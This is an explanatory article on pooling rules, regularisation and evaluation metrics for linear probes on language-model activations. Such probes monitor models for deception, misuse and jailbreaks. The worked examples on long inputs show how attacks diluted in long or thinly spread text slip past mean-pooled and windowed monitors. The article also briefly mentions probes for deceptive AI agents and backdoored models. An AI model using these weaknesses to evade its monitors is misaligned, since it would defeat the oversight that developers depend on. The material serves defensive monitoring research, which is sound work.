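# Pooling methods and regularisation for linear probes on model activations

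## What is an activation probe, and why must it combine tokens?

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the internal states of the neural network processing it. Researchers train probes to detect, for example, whether a chatbot's answer is deceptive or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Training the probe does not change the network. A language model produces a separate internal state for each token, or small piece of text, so the probe needs a rule, called pooling, for turning many states into one prediction. Designers also often restrict the probe's thousands of adjustable weights to stop it from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Such restrictions are called regularisation.

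### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The layers also use information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a sentence can contain information about the whole sentence.

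Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each of its activations has 8,192 entries. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses activations from layer 31, where early probes trained on part of the data had done well on the rest. At that one layer, a text of 200 tokens yields a table of 200 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 1.6 million numbers.

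### The linear probe and its loss

A linear probe scores a single activation x with a weighted sum:

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D + b

Here D is the number of entries in the activation, w holds one weight per entry, and b is a constant called the bias. A positive weight means a high value in that entry counts as evidence for the property. This is ordinary logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. Their worked example classifies film reviews with six hand-made features, such as the number of positive words. A probe's features are the entries of the activation, which nobody designed.

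The score z can be any number, so logistic regression uses the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), to convert it to a number p between 0 and 1. This is the estimated probability that the property is present. A score of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12.

Training means finding the weights and bias that make these probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For an example with label y, which is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent, the loss is

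−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the label is 1 and the probe outputs 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the probe outputs 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. An optimiser adjusts the weights step by step to lower the average loss. When each example is a single fixed vector, this problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Some more elaborate probes lack this guarantee, and their results can depend on the random starting weights.

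### From studying layers to monitoring models

Probes began as a research tool. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that represent words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the same idea for image models in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained a separate probe at each of several layers of ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, to predict what the picture showed. The error fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer probed.

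Later layers make the answer easier for a linear classifier to extract, which is what a linear probe measures, but they can't add information about the picture that was missing from the layer before. Belinkov warns that a successful probe shows that a property correlates with the activations, not that the model uses the property for anything. This warning matters a great deal to anyone who wants to explain a model, but less to someone who only wants an alarm, provided that the correlation still holds on the texts where the alarm will run.

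Raising alarms has since become a major use of probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) lists earlier work that trained probes to detect false statements, deceptive responses, requests that a model will refuse, and imminent misbehaviour in models with a deliberately planted backdoor. Probes are attractive because they add little computation. A company could have a second language model check every conversation, but if that model is as capable as the first, the bill may double. A probe instead reuses activations that the monitored model already computes to respond. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a simple averaging probe takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 140 billion for a pass through Llama-3.3-70B. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that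 Google DeepMind now uses probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini.

### Why the tokens need pooling

A linear probe takes one vector as input, but a text has one vector per token, and the number of tokens varies from text to text. Joining the vectors end to end would not help, since the probe would need a different number of weights for each text length.

Labels usually apply to whole texts rather than to individual tokens. For example, an annotator can easily mark the request "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", taken from Kramár and colleagues, as harmful, but no single token is obviously the harmful one. The training procedure therefore needs a rule that connects the text's single label to its individual tokens.

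A designer can pool the token vectors and score the result, or score each token and pool the scores. The order makes no difference for averaging, because the weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums, but it does for most other rules. The designer must also decide which tokens to include. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a "detection mask", a list of the tokens that enter the pool, and compares taking the last of them, averaging over them, and averaging with learned weights.

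The choice of pooling rule can change the results considerably. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of compliance detectors, varied only the pooling rule and measured performance by AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. Averaged over 20 domains, the last token alone gave 0.952, the maximum over tokens 0.885, and the mean over all tokens 0.853. Restricting the mean to tokens of the model's response raised it to 0.932. The audit's detector was a simpler relative of logistic regression that takes its direction from the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and the other rules were variations on a set-up already built around the last token. McKenzie and colleagues found a very different order when they looked for conversations with serious real-world stakes. The last token did consistently badly, while the mean was among the three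 best of six rules. They suggest this is because the stakes often depend on the context of the entire conversation. Given these two results, no pooling rule can be adopted as a default without checking.

### Overfitting and penalties

A probe overfits when it picks up patterns that exist in its training examples only by chance. Linear probes on large models are prone to this because they have many weights. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 labelled texts and pools the activations for each into one vector of 8,192 entries. With more weights than examples, some setting of the weights will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

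Randomised labels are a useful check because a probe can only get them right by memorising. Belinkov describes how Hewitt and Liang trained probes a second time on such labels and subtracted this accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. They called the difference selectivity, and it tended to be high for linear probes and low for more flexible, non-linear ones. Alain and Bengio had already worried that a probe with too many inputs would give meaningless readings, so they reduced the number of inputs. For one image model they kept 1,000 randomly chosen features per layer. For ResNet-50 they pooled each layer's features over the positions in the image, an early use of pooling that also served to limit overfitting.

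A penalty works on the weights instead of the inputs. The optimiser minimises

average cross-entropy loss + λ × (size of the weights)

where λ is a number that sets how much size costs. A large weight now has to pay for itself by lowering the loss on many examples, and a weight that only helps with two or three odd texts rarely does. The two common versions differ in how they measure size:

- The L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and it shrinks all of them towards zero.
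- The L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and it sets many of them to exactly zero.

If λ is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if it is too large, the probe can't fit the real pattern. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one that performs best on validation data, which are examples set aside for such choices. The scale of the inputs also matters, because an entry with large values needs only a small weight to have the same effect, so the penalty affects it less. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of deceptive reports by AI agents that use software tools, therefore rescales every entry to the same spread before applying an L2 penalty.

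### Measuring a probe

A probe outputs a score, and whoever runs it must choose a threshold above which a text is flagged. Texts that have the property are positives, and the others are negatives. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the probe wrongly flags. The true positive rate is the share of positives that it catches, and the false negative rate is the share that it misses, so these two add up to 100%. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also wrongly flags more negatives.

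AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", avoids the choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. This makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it can look good when the probe would do badly in use. Ten invented scores show how. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.96, 0.88 and 0.81, and seven harmless ones score 0.93, 0.45, 0.38, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.07. There are 21 ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one, and the harmful one scores higher in 19 of them. The AUROC is 19/21, or about 0.90. Here is what happens at two thresholds:

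| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 100% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 33% | 0% |

If the operator cannot accept any false alarms, a single high-scoring harmless request forces a threshold that misses two of the three harmful ones. If all ten scores drop by half, as might happen on an unfamiliar kind of text, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold of 0.50 now catches none of the harmful requests.

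Operators want very low false positive rates because what they are looking for is rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% will raise about 10,000 false alarms per million requests, and at most 100 correct ones. Many papers therefore report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. They set the threshold so that the probe flags one negative in a hundred, and measure the share of positives it catches. Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold on validation data and report a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

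McKenzie and colleagues' probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91, but the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate. The best language model in their comparison caught 55%. They conclude that such a probe should not act alone where false alarms affect users, but could serve as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a more compute-intensive check.

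The probe for false claims in Zhang and colleagues is a more extreme case. Its AUROC was 0.979, and it caught 18.9% of deceptive runs at a 1% false positive rate, 56.8% at 2% and 100% at 5%. The test had only 37 deceptive runs, so 18.9% is seven runs. The false positive rate is also measured per turn, while the true positive rate is measured per run, and runs average 16 turns across the benchmark. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs of that length.

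### Three kinds of generalisation

All these measures depend on which texts the researcher uses for the test. The easiest test uses held-out texts, which come from the same source as the training texts but were not used in training. A probe that has only memorised its training examples will fail this test, so it is the most direct test for overfitting.

A harder test uses new kinds of text. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested it on material such as medical transcripts and posts about mental health. This systematic difference between training and test texts is called a distribution shift, and testing under one can reveal faults that don't show up on held-out texts from the training source. Their probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when they removed the word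 "emergency". If that word is associated with high stakes in the training texts, it will be in held-out texts from the same source too, so a probe that relies on it will score well on them. For the same reason, a penalty on the weights may do little to reduce that reliance.

Much longer texts are also a distribution shift, and they can make the pooling rule itself fail. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or in between entire code repositories. Harmless prompts that they built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones at the same threshold. Training on long texts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones in their experiments, so they looked instead for pooling rules that would carry over from short texts to long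 ones.

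## What does each pooling rule compute?

Let x_t be the activation of token t in a text of n tokens, and z_t = w·x_t + b its score from a linear probe. This table shows how the main pooling rules turn the n scores into one text score z, with their results for an invented text whose six tokens score −3, 0, 5, 4, 1 and −1:

| Rule | Text score z | Result for the six scores |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | z_n | −1 |
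| Mean | (z₁ + … + z_n)/n | 1 |
| Max | largest z_t | 5 |
| Min | smallest z_t | −3 |
| Softmax, temperature φ | Σ a_t z_t, with a_t = exp(z_t/φ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/φ) | 2.49 at φ = 5 |
| Rolling mean, window T | largest average of T neighbouring scores | 4.5 at T = 2 |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | largest e_t, with e_t = αz_t + (1 − α)e_{t−1} and e₀ = 0 | 3.06 at α = 0.5 |
| Attention | Σ a_t (v·x_t), with a_t = exp(q·x_t) / Σ_s exp(q·x_s) | depends on q and v |
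| MultiMax | Σ_h (largest v_h·x_t over the tokens) | depends on the heads v_h |

### Multiple-instance learning

Multiple-instance learning, a framework from the late 1990s, dealt with connecting one label to many items long before researchers built probes for language models. Each training example is a bag of instances, and only the bag has a label. For example, a doctor may label a whole tissue slide as malignant without marking the cells. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) states the usual assumption that a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is positive. If the hidden instance labels y₁ to y_K are each 0 or 1, the bag's label is the largest of them.

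For a probe, the text is the bag and the tokens are the instances. This analogy is imperfect because Ilse and colleagues assume that instances are unordered and independent, while a token's activation depends on the tokens before it. The property may also not belong to any single token, as when a conversation's stakes only become clear from the whole context. The analogy works better for a short attack hidden in harmless text, where it favours the max, which needs only one high-scoring token.

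### Rules that select single tokens

Last-token pooling uses only the final token's score, so it works only if the model's layers have already carried the relevant information to that token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues encourage this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). They append a question asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, and probe the question's last token. Because the model has to process the extra tokens, they estimate that this method takes about 3% of the main model's computation, compared with 0.1% for a mean probe. Both figures are rough because Anthropic does not disclose the architecture.

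Max pooling gives a text a high score if any token scores high, while min pooling does so only if every token scores high. A single harmless token can keep the minimum low, so min pooling alone is poor at detecting hidden attacks, though one gated probe combines it with max pooling.

The MultiMax probe, which Kramár and colleagues designed for long inputs, takes the maximum over tokens separately for each of several heads and adds the results. The heads can select different tokens, so one might respond to the name of a program early in a prompt and another to a request for attack code near the end. In their versions of both the MultiMax and attention probes, a small neural network first transforms each activation, so the whole probe is not linear.

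### Averages over short windows

The rolling-mean rule averages the scores of T neighbouring tokens at every position and keeps the highest average. It is the same as the max when T is 1 and the mean when T is the length of the text. McKenzie and colleagues use a window of 40 tokens. Kramár and colleagues use 10 and weight the tokens inside each window by attention. They divide the weighted sum by the window's total attention, so tokens outside the window can't dilute its score.

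An exponential moving average (EMA) gives older scores gradually less weight. With α = 0.5, the current token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth, so the last three tokens account for 87.5% of the weight. Cunningham and colleagues introduced the EMA probe because dangerous content may be a very small part of a long input, and the other tokens then outweigh it in a mean. They train the probe with mean pooling and use the maximum of the moving average at test time.

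### Weighted averages

Softmax pooling gives high-scoring tokens more weight, and the temperature φ sets how much more. At a very high temperature all the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to the mean. At a temperature near zero, the top token has almost all the weight and the result is close to the max. The six scores from the first table show the transition:

| Temperature φ | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
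|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text score | 1.08 | 2.49 | 4.65 | 4.99 |

McKenzie and colleagues use a temperature of 5. In *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018) instead learn the temperature during training. They write it as a multiplier, α = 1/φ, so α = 0 gives the mean. A negative α favours low scores, and the pooled score approaches the minimum as α becomes more negative.

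An attention probe learns two vectors, v and q. For each token, the value v·x_t measures how strongly the token indicates the property, and the attention score q·x_t determines how much the token counts. Softmax pooling uses the same number for both. McKenzie and colleagues use one such pair of vectors. EleutherAI, a research group that published a library for these probes, uses several pairs, called heads, and adds a learned preference for early or late positions. With an extremely strong preference for late positions, the probe becomes a last-token probe. Ilse and colleagues' earlier version computes the attention score with a small two-layer network instead of a single weighted sum.

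Softmax weights add up to 1, so every extra token takes some weight from the others. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores inside the softmax stay between fixed limits, each item's weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of items grows. McFee and colleagues derive a bound for a softmax that acts on probabilities between 0 and 1. In a bag of 100 instances, no instance can have more than 2.7% of the weight, compared with 1% under equal weighting. Their pooling therefore behaves more like the mean as bags get larger, and a lower temperature can delay this but not prevent it.

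### Pooling vectors and pooling scores

Pooling the vectors and pooling the scores give the same result not only for the plain mean but for any weights a_t that add up to 1, including attention weights:

w·(a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n) + b = a₁(w·x₁ + b) + … + a_n(w·x_n + b)

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes an attention probe as classifying a weighted average of activations, while McKenzie and colleagues describe it as averaging token values. Both calculations give the same number.

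Max pooling can give different results depending on whether the max is taken over the token scores or over each dimension of the activations. Suppose two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe has weights (1, −1) and no bias. The token scores are 3 and −3, so their max is 3. The max per dimension is (3, 3), which scores 0. With weights of (1, 1), both tokens score 3, but (3, 3) scores 6. Neither token has the activation (3, 3). In a long text, the 8,192 entries of such a vector could come from thousands of different tokens, and the probe would be scoring a combination that never occurred in the text.

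Studies use "max pooling" for both calculations. McKenzie and colleagues take the highest score that the trained probe gives to any token. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), a benchmark of 19 pooling strategies, can't compute its max this way because it turns every passage into one vector before fitting the probe. A result for one kind of max is therefore weak evidence about the other. MultiMax is closer to McKenzie and colleagues' version, since it compares tokens along directions learned in training rather than along the fixed dimensions of the activation.

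The result of mean pooling also depends on whether the probe applies the sigmoid before or after averaging. If 20 tokens score 10 and 80 tokens score −2, the mean score is 0.4, and the sigmoid of that is a probability of 0.60. Applying the sigmoid to each token first and then averaging gives 0.30, because no token can contribute more than 1, however high its score. Ilse and colleagues call the mean a bad choice for pooling instance scores, although they think it could work for pooling vectors. Their instance scores are probabilities, so the objection doesn't carry over to linear probes that average raw scores.

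The EMA probe has two published versions. Cunningham and colleagues smooth probabilities, while the formula in Kramár and colleagues smooths raw scores. If a stray token scores 20 in a long run of tokens at −2, the smoothed probability peaks at 0.56, but the smoothed raw score peaks at 9, which corresponds to a probability above 0.999.

### Which tokens does the probe learn from?

The pooling rule also decides which tokens influence training. For a text with label y and predicted probability p, one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes the weights in proportion to

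(y − p) × (g₁x₁ + … + g_n x_n)

where g_t is the rate at which the text score rises when token t's score rises. A token with g_t = 0 has no effect on that step.

| Rule used in training | g_t |
|---|---|
| Last token | 1 for the last token, 0 for the others |
| Mean | 1/n for every token |
| Max or min | 1 for the selected token, 0 for the others |
| Rolling mean | 1/T for each token in the best window, 0 for the others |
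| Softmax | a_t [1 + (z_t − z)/φ] |
| Attention | a_t for the value; a_t (v·x_t − z) for the attention score |
| MultiMax | for each head, 1 for its selected token, 0 for the others |

With max pooling, each training step uses only one token from a 200-token text. McFee and colleagues note that this is worst at the start of training, when the scores are essentially random and so is the selected token. They describe max training as generally unstable and sensitive to its starting point. This is partly because the problem is no longer convex. Lowering the highest score in a negative text is still a convex problem, but in a positive text training raises the score of one token, and the final weights can depend on which token is selected.

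Mean pooling has the opposite weakness. If 20 tokens of a 200-token prompt contain an attack, the other 180 make up 90% of the average activation, and training uses them all as evidence of harm. Much of this effect cancels out if similar tokens are also common in the harmless training texts. Otherwise, the probe learns to respond to them.

Softmax pooling spreads the gradient over all the tokens but favours the high-scoring ones. A token's share of the gradient is negative if it scores more than φ below the text score, so in a positive text, training pushes such tokens down and the rest up. An attention probe can start close to mean pooling. EleutherAI initialises the query vector q to zero, so a token's content doesn't affect its weight until training changes q.

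*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe to score a response at every token as the model writes it. The labels cover whole exchanges, so a harmful exchange may begin with many tokens that show no sign of harm. During training, the raw scores are averaged over a sliding window so that one stray token can't mark a whole exchange as harmful. The loss is also weighted with a softmax, which directs the gradient towards the tokens that matter most for the label. This lets the probe score the beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless without a large penalty. The paper reports that both changes are crucial for performance.

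### Training with one rule and testing with another

Training only controls the score that enters the loss. Under mean pooling, a harmless text with token scores of 5, −3, −4 and −2 has a text score of −1, so the loss is small and training can leave the token score of 5 unchanged. If the probe is then tested with max pooling, the same text scores 5.

Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, measured the effect in sound recordings. They trained neural networks on about 50,000 ten-second clips to recognise 17 vehicle and warning sounds, with labels that apply only to whole clips. On 488 test clips, the five rules made similar numbers of mistakes about which sounds a clip contained. The networks differed much more when they had to find the sounds within single seconds:

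| Pooling rule in training | Sounds missed, of 4,360 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 3,154 | 1,253 |
| Mean | 2,246 | 3,758 |
| Softmax | 2,239 | 3,437 |
| Attention | 2,434 | 3,309 |
| Linear softmax (weights equal to the probabilities) | 2,528 | 2,187 |

The max-trained network had the most misses because only one moment per clip received a gradient during training. The mean, softmax and attention networks raised nearly three times as many false alarms as the max-trained network, because training did not penalise high scores at some moments when low scores elsewhere kept the clip's overall score down. These networks were far more flexible than a linear probe, so the gaps may differ in size for linear probes, but the gradient argument still applies.

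Wang and colleagues derive a further problem with attention from its gradient. The network can lower the score of a negative clip by reducing the high values or by moving its attention to moments where the values are already low. In the second case, the high values remain but receive little weight. McKenzie and colleagues show this pattern in a trained probe. The word "jammer" had a high value in one prompt, but the probe attended to milder words such as "research" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. A max over the same values would have selected "jammer".

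Kramár and colleagues tested such combinations. Probes trained and tested with attention wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Probes trained with attention but tested with MultiMax flagged 70.5%. When they used MultiMax in training as well, the rate was 3.3% again. They chose a separate threshold for each combination, so the increase didn't come from reusing the attention probe's threshold, although their validation texts differed in kind from the test texts. The probe trained with attention and tested with MultiMax also flagged more of the real attacks, missing only 2.7% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 30.5% for the probe trained with MultiMax.

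A mismatch between the training and test pooling rules doesn't always make a probe worse. When probes trained with rolling-mean attention were tested with MultiMax, the false positive rate on the same conversations stayed at 11.5% with 10 heads but rose from 6.6% to 24.6% with 20. All these rates are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 conversations and that the smaller differences come from a few of them. A rolling mean over ten tokens is already close to a max, so a high score is less likely to be averaged away during training than with attention over a whole text.

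### A worked example on length

A simple model shows why text length affects the rules differently. Suppose every harmless token's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack consists of 20 adjacent tokens whose scores are shifted up by 6. The probe's weights stay the same, and only the number of harmless tokens around the attack changes.

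The attack adds 20 × 6 = 120 to the sum of the scores, so it raises the mean by 120/n. The mean's standard deviation is 1/√n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 120/√n. This ratio falls by a factor of ten when the text becomes a hundred times longer.

Suppose the operator sets a threshold of 4 for the max. A single harmless token exceeds it with probability about 0.00003, so the chance that at least one of n tokens does is 1 − (1 − 0.00003)^n, which grows quickly with n. The attack is almost certain to exceed the threshold whatever n is.

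In harmless text, a ten-token rolling mean has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32. A harmless window would have to be more than 12 standard deviations above average to reach 4, while a window inside the attack averages 6.

| Tokens in the text | Signal-to-noise ratio of the mean | AUROC of the mean | Harmless texts flagged by the max | Harmless texts flagged by the rolling mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
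| 100 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.3% | almost none |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 27% | almost none |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.53 | almost 100% | almost none |

Taking the mean dilutes an attack's signal as the text gets longer. At a million tokens, the mean ranks texts barely better than chance, so no threshold works well. A fixed threshold fails at much shorter lengths. A threshold of 0.6 works perfectly at 100 tokens, where the attack raises the mean to 1.2, but at 10,000 tokens the attack raises it to only 0.012. Kramár and colleagues' mean probe also missed nearly all the long attacks.

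The max still ranks these texts almost perfectly at a million tokens, but a threshold of 4 is too low. Raising it to 6 would cut false alarms to about 0.1% and still catch practically every attack. An operator who had tested only short texts would have no reason to raise it, however, because a threshold of 4 looks fine at 100 tokens. If the shift is 3 instead of 6, a higher threshold no longer helps, because the highest of the 20 attack scores and the highest of a million harmless scores both average about 4.9. The rolling mean can still separate attacks from harmless texts, since attack windows average 3 and the highest harmless window is only about 1.5.

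Softmax pooling falls between these cases. With a shift of 6 and a temperature of 1, the attack tokens get about 99% of the weight when the input has 100 tokens, 45% at 10,000 and 0.8% at a million. With a temperature of 5, their share is below 1% at 10,000 tokens.

The rolling mean works best when the window is about as long as the attack. In this model, a 20-token window has a signal-to-noise ratio of 27, compared with 19 for windows of 10 or 40 tokens. The 40-token window needs a lower threshold than the 10-token window because half of it is harmless text, which reduces its average to 3. An attacker who spreads the harmful tokens thinly across a long text would make any of these windows less effective.

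Real token scores are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a context. A whole harmless passage about network security may score high, so averaging over ten tokens removes less of the noise. If the ten scores in each window had a correlation of 0.5, the rolling mean's standard deviation would rise from 0.32 to 0.74, and it could flag up to about 3% of harmless million-token texts. Real scores may also produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution does, which would hurt the max most. The example illustrates the mechanism, but its percentages can't predict an actual probe's error rates.

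## Which pooling rule works best on text like the training text?

When the test texts come from the same source as the training texts and are about as long, most pooling rules score within a few hundredths of AUROC of each other, and the best rule varies by task. In the broadest comparison, PoolBench, Agarwal tested 19 rules on 17 concepts, including toxicity, academic tone and hedging (cautious wording such as "may" or "perhaps"), using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B).

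### PoolBench's overall ranking

For most concepts, Agarwal collected about 700 training passages that have the concept and 700 that lack it. Most passages are 300 to 500 tokens long, though those for toxicity can be as short as 15. Each rule turns a passage into one vector, and a logistic-regression probe learns to classify the vectors. The scores come from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the passages into five parts, or folds, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth. It repeats this until every fold has served as the test. Here are the results for seven of the rules, with each rule's average rank among the 19 (1 is best):

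| Pooling rule | Mean AUROC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical averaging | 0.780 | 4.7 |
| Mean | 0.770 | 7.0 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.766 | 12.3 |
| One random token | 0.765 | 7.9 |
| Last token | 0.764 | 13.1 |
| Max | 0.748 | 11.6 |
| First token | 0.502 | 13.0 |

The first token performs at chance because it is the same start marker in every passage. PoolBench takes the max of each activation dimension across tokens, so max pooling's low score is only weak evidence about probes that score each token and use the highest score. None of the 19 rules learns from the labels how much weight to give each token, so the benchmark provides no evidence about attention probes or MultiMax.

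Hierarchical averaging splits a passage into four segments, averages the activations within each, and then averages the four results. If the segments are equally long, the result is the plain mean. A passage of 301 tokens splits into three segments of 76 tokens and one of 73, so each token's weight is within about 3% of its weight in the plain mean. Yet on Llama, hierarchical averaging beats the mean by 0.02 on the sentiment of film reviews and by 0.08 on conditionality (statements with an "if"). Such a small change in the weights is unlikely to explain these gains, so the benchmark's code may calculate something other than the printed formula.

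Other entries raise the same doubt. Two rules have the same formula, which selects the first token, but they score 0.502 and 0.663. The rule that keeps one random token scores within 0.002 of the mean for most concepts on Llama, which is hard to explain if it keeps only one. Agarwal also reports that a software fault turned one grammar-based rule into the plain mean, which leaves 18 distinct rules. The plain mean scores 0.01 lower than hierarchical averaging, but it is clear what the plain mean computes.

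Agarwal finds the last token significantly worse than hierarchical averaging. Their average ranks differ by 8.4, and the test requires a difference of at least 8.1. The last token is only 6.2 places behind the plain mean, so the printed ranks don't establish a difference between the two rules that researchers use most. Those ranks cover all 17 concepts while the test covers 11, so a comparison on the 11 alone could come out differently.

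The choice of layer may also favour averaging slightly, because Agarwal picked each model's layer by how well the mean did there. The paper treats the correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 between scores at different layers as evidence that the ranking of the rules doesn't depend on the layer, but the correlation would be high even if the ranking changed. This is because it covers every combination of concept and rule, and scores range from below 0.4 on some concepts to 1.0 on others.

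The average gaps are small partly because many concepts are very easy. For academic tone, the positive passages are research abstracts and the negative ones are Reddit posts. For bureaucratic language, they are summaries of US bills and Yelp reviews. Almost any token gives away the source, and on Llama the mean scores at least 0.999 on six such concepts. Agarwal therefore singles out six concepts of medium difficulty and reports that hierarchical averaging beats the last token on them by 0.042 to 0.113 for each concept and model. The detailed results for Llama don't agree with this. Here are five of the six concepts:

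| Concept (Llama-3.1-8B) | Last token | Mean | Hierarchical averaging | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.834 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.775 |
| Numerical precision | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.993 |
| Frustration | 0.870 | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.809 |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.934 | 0.878 | 0.898 | 0.839 |
| Conditionality | 0.693 | 0.416 | 0.492 | 0.465 |

Only toxicity has a gap in the reported range. Last-token pooling does better on sentiment by 0.037 and on conditionality by 0.200, so the choice of rule can matter a lot for a single concept even though the overall averages are close. In the same benchmark, the gap between the best and worst ways of fitting the direction was about nine times the gap between hierarchical averaging and last-token pooling.

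### Why do some concepts score below chance?

The average score over the rules and models was 0.389 for causation, 0.405 for hedging, 0.408 for contrast and 0.412 for legal formality. Negation density, which measures how often a passage uses words such as "not", averaged 0.429 on Llama. All five concepts use matched pairs of a passage and a copy rewritten to remove the relevant words, which for causation are connectives that mark a cause.

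Agarwal concludes that the models don't represent these concepts in a usable form at the chosen layer, so no pooling rule could help. Two results support this reading. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, and neither did a reference method that weights tokens by how strongly they influence the model's output.

However, a probe without useful information should score about 0.5, not 0.39. With 700 passages per class, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 0.015. Mean pooling scores 0.408 for causation on Llama, about six standard errors below 0.5, so something must be pushing the probe towards wrong answers.

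Splitting the pairs across folds could do this. Suppose the activations of the two copies are s + d and s − d, where s is everything they share, such as topic and style, and d is the small difference made by the rewriting. If the positive copy is in the training folds, the probe can lower its loss by memorising that this s is positive, since it has 4,096 weights on Llama and only about 1,120 training passages. The negative copy in the test fold then gets a high score because it has the same s. Likewise, a positive copy in the test fold gets a low score if its negative copy was used in training.

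If the folds ignore the pairing, four in five test passages have their twin in the training data. With normally distributed scores and no real signal, shifting those passages' scores by only a quarter of a standard deviation toward the wrong class lowers the AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.39.

Agarwal doesn't state whether the two halves of a pair always went into the same fold, so the published description can't settle the matter. Several results fit the split-pair explanation:

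- None of the ten concepts with independently collected negatives averages below 0.5.
- The first token, which can't identify a passage's source, scores 0.499 on causation.
- The neural network did worse than the linear probe on all five concepts, by up to 0.18, as one would expect if memorisation is harmful. This evidence is shaky, because the paper also lists two of the five among the concepts on which the network did at least 0.03 better.

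Frustration also uses matched pairs but scores well above chance. This doesn't rule out the explanation, since rewriting an angry passage may change its activations enough to outweigh any memorisation. A complete lack of information would also be surprising, because Agarwal rejected negative passages that contained a concept's marker words. A simple word search should therefore separate the classes fairly well.

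Repeating the test with both members of each pair in the same fold would distinguish the two explanations. The scores should rise only to about 0.5 if the models lack the information, but some could rise well above 0.5 if splitting the pairs caused the problem.

Until someone runs this test, these concepts make the overall ranking hard to interpret. The first token has a slightly better average rank than the last token, 13.0 against 13.1, because a useless score of 0.5 beats scores near 0.4. Leaving out all seven matched-pair concepts changes the order on Llama:

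| Rule (Llama-3.1-8B) | All 17 concepts | Ten concepts without matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical averaging | 0.780 | 0.967 |
| Mean | 0.767 | 0.965 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.958 |
| Max | 0.751 | 0.925 |

Last-token pooling scores higher than mean pooling over all 17 concepts but lower over the ten. Both gaps are about 0.01 or less, and one concept, conditionality, accounts for the last token's lead. The max per dimension scores lowest of the four rules in both columns, which is a more robust result.

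### Where is the evidence in the text?

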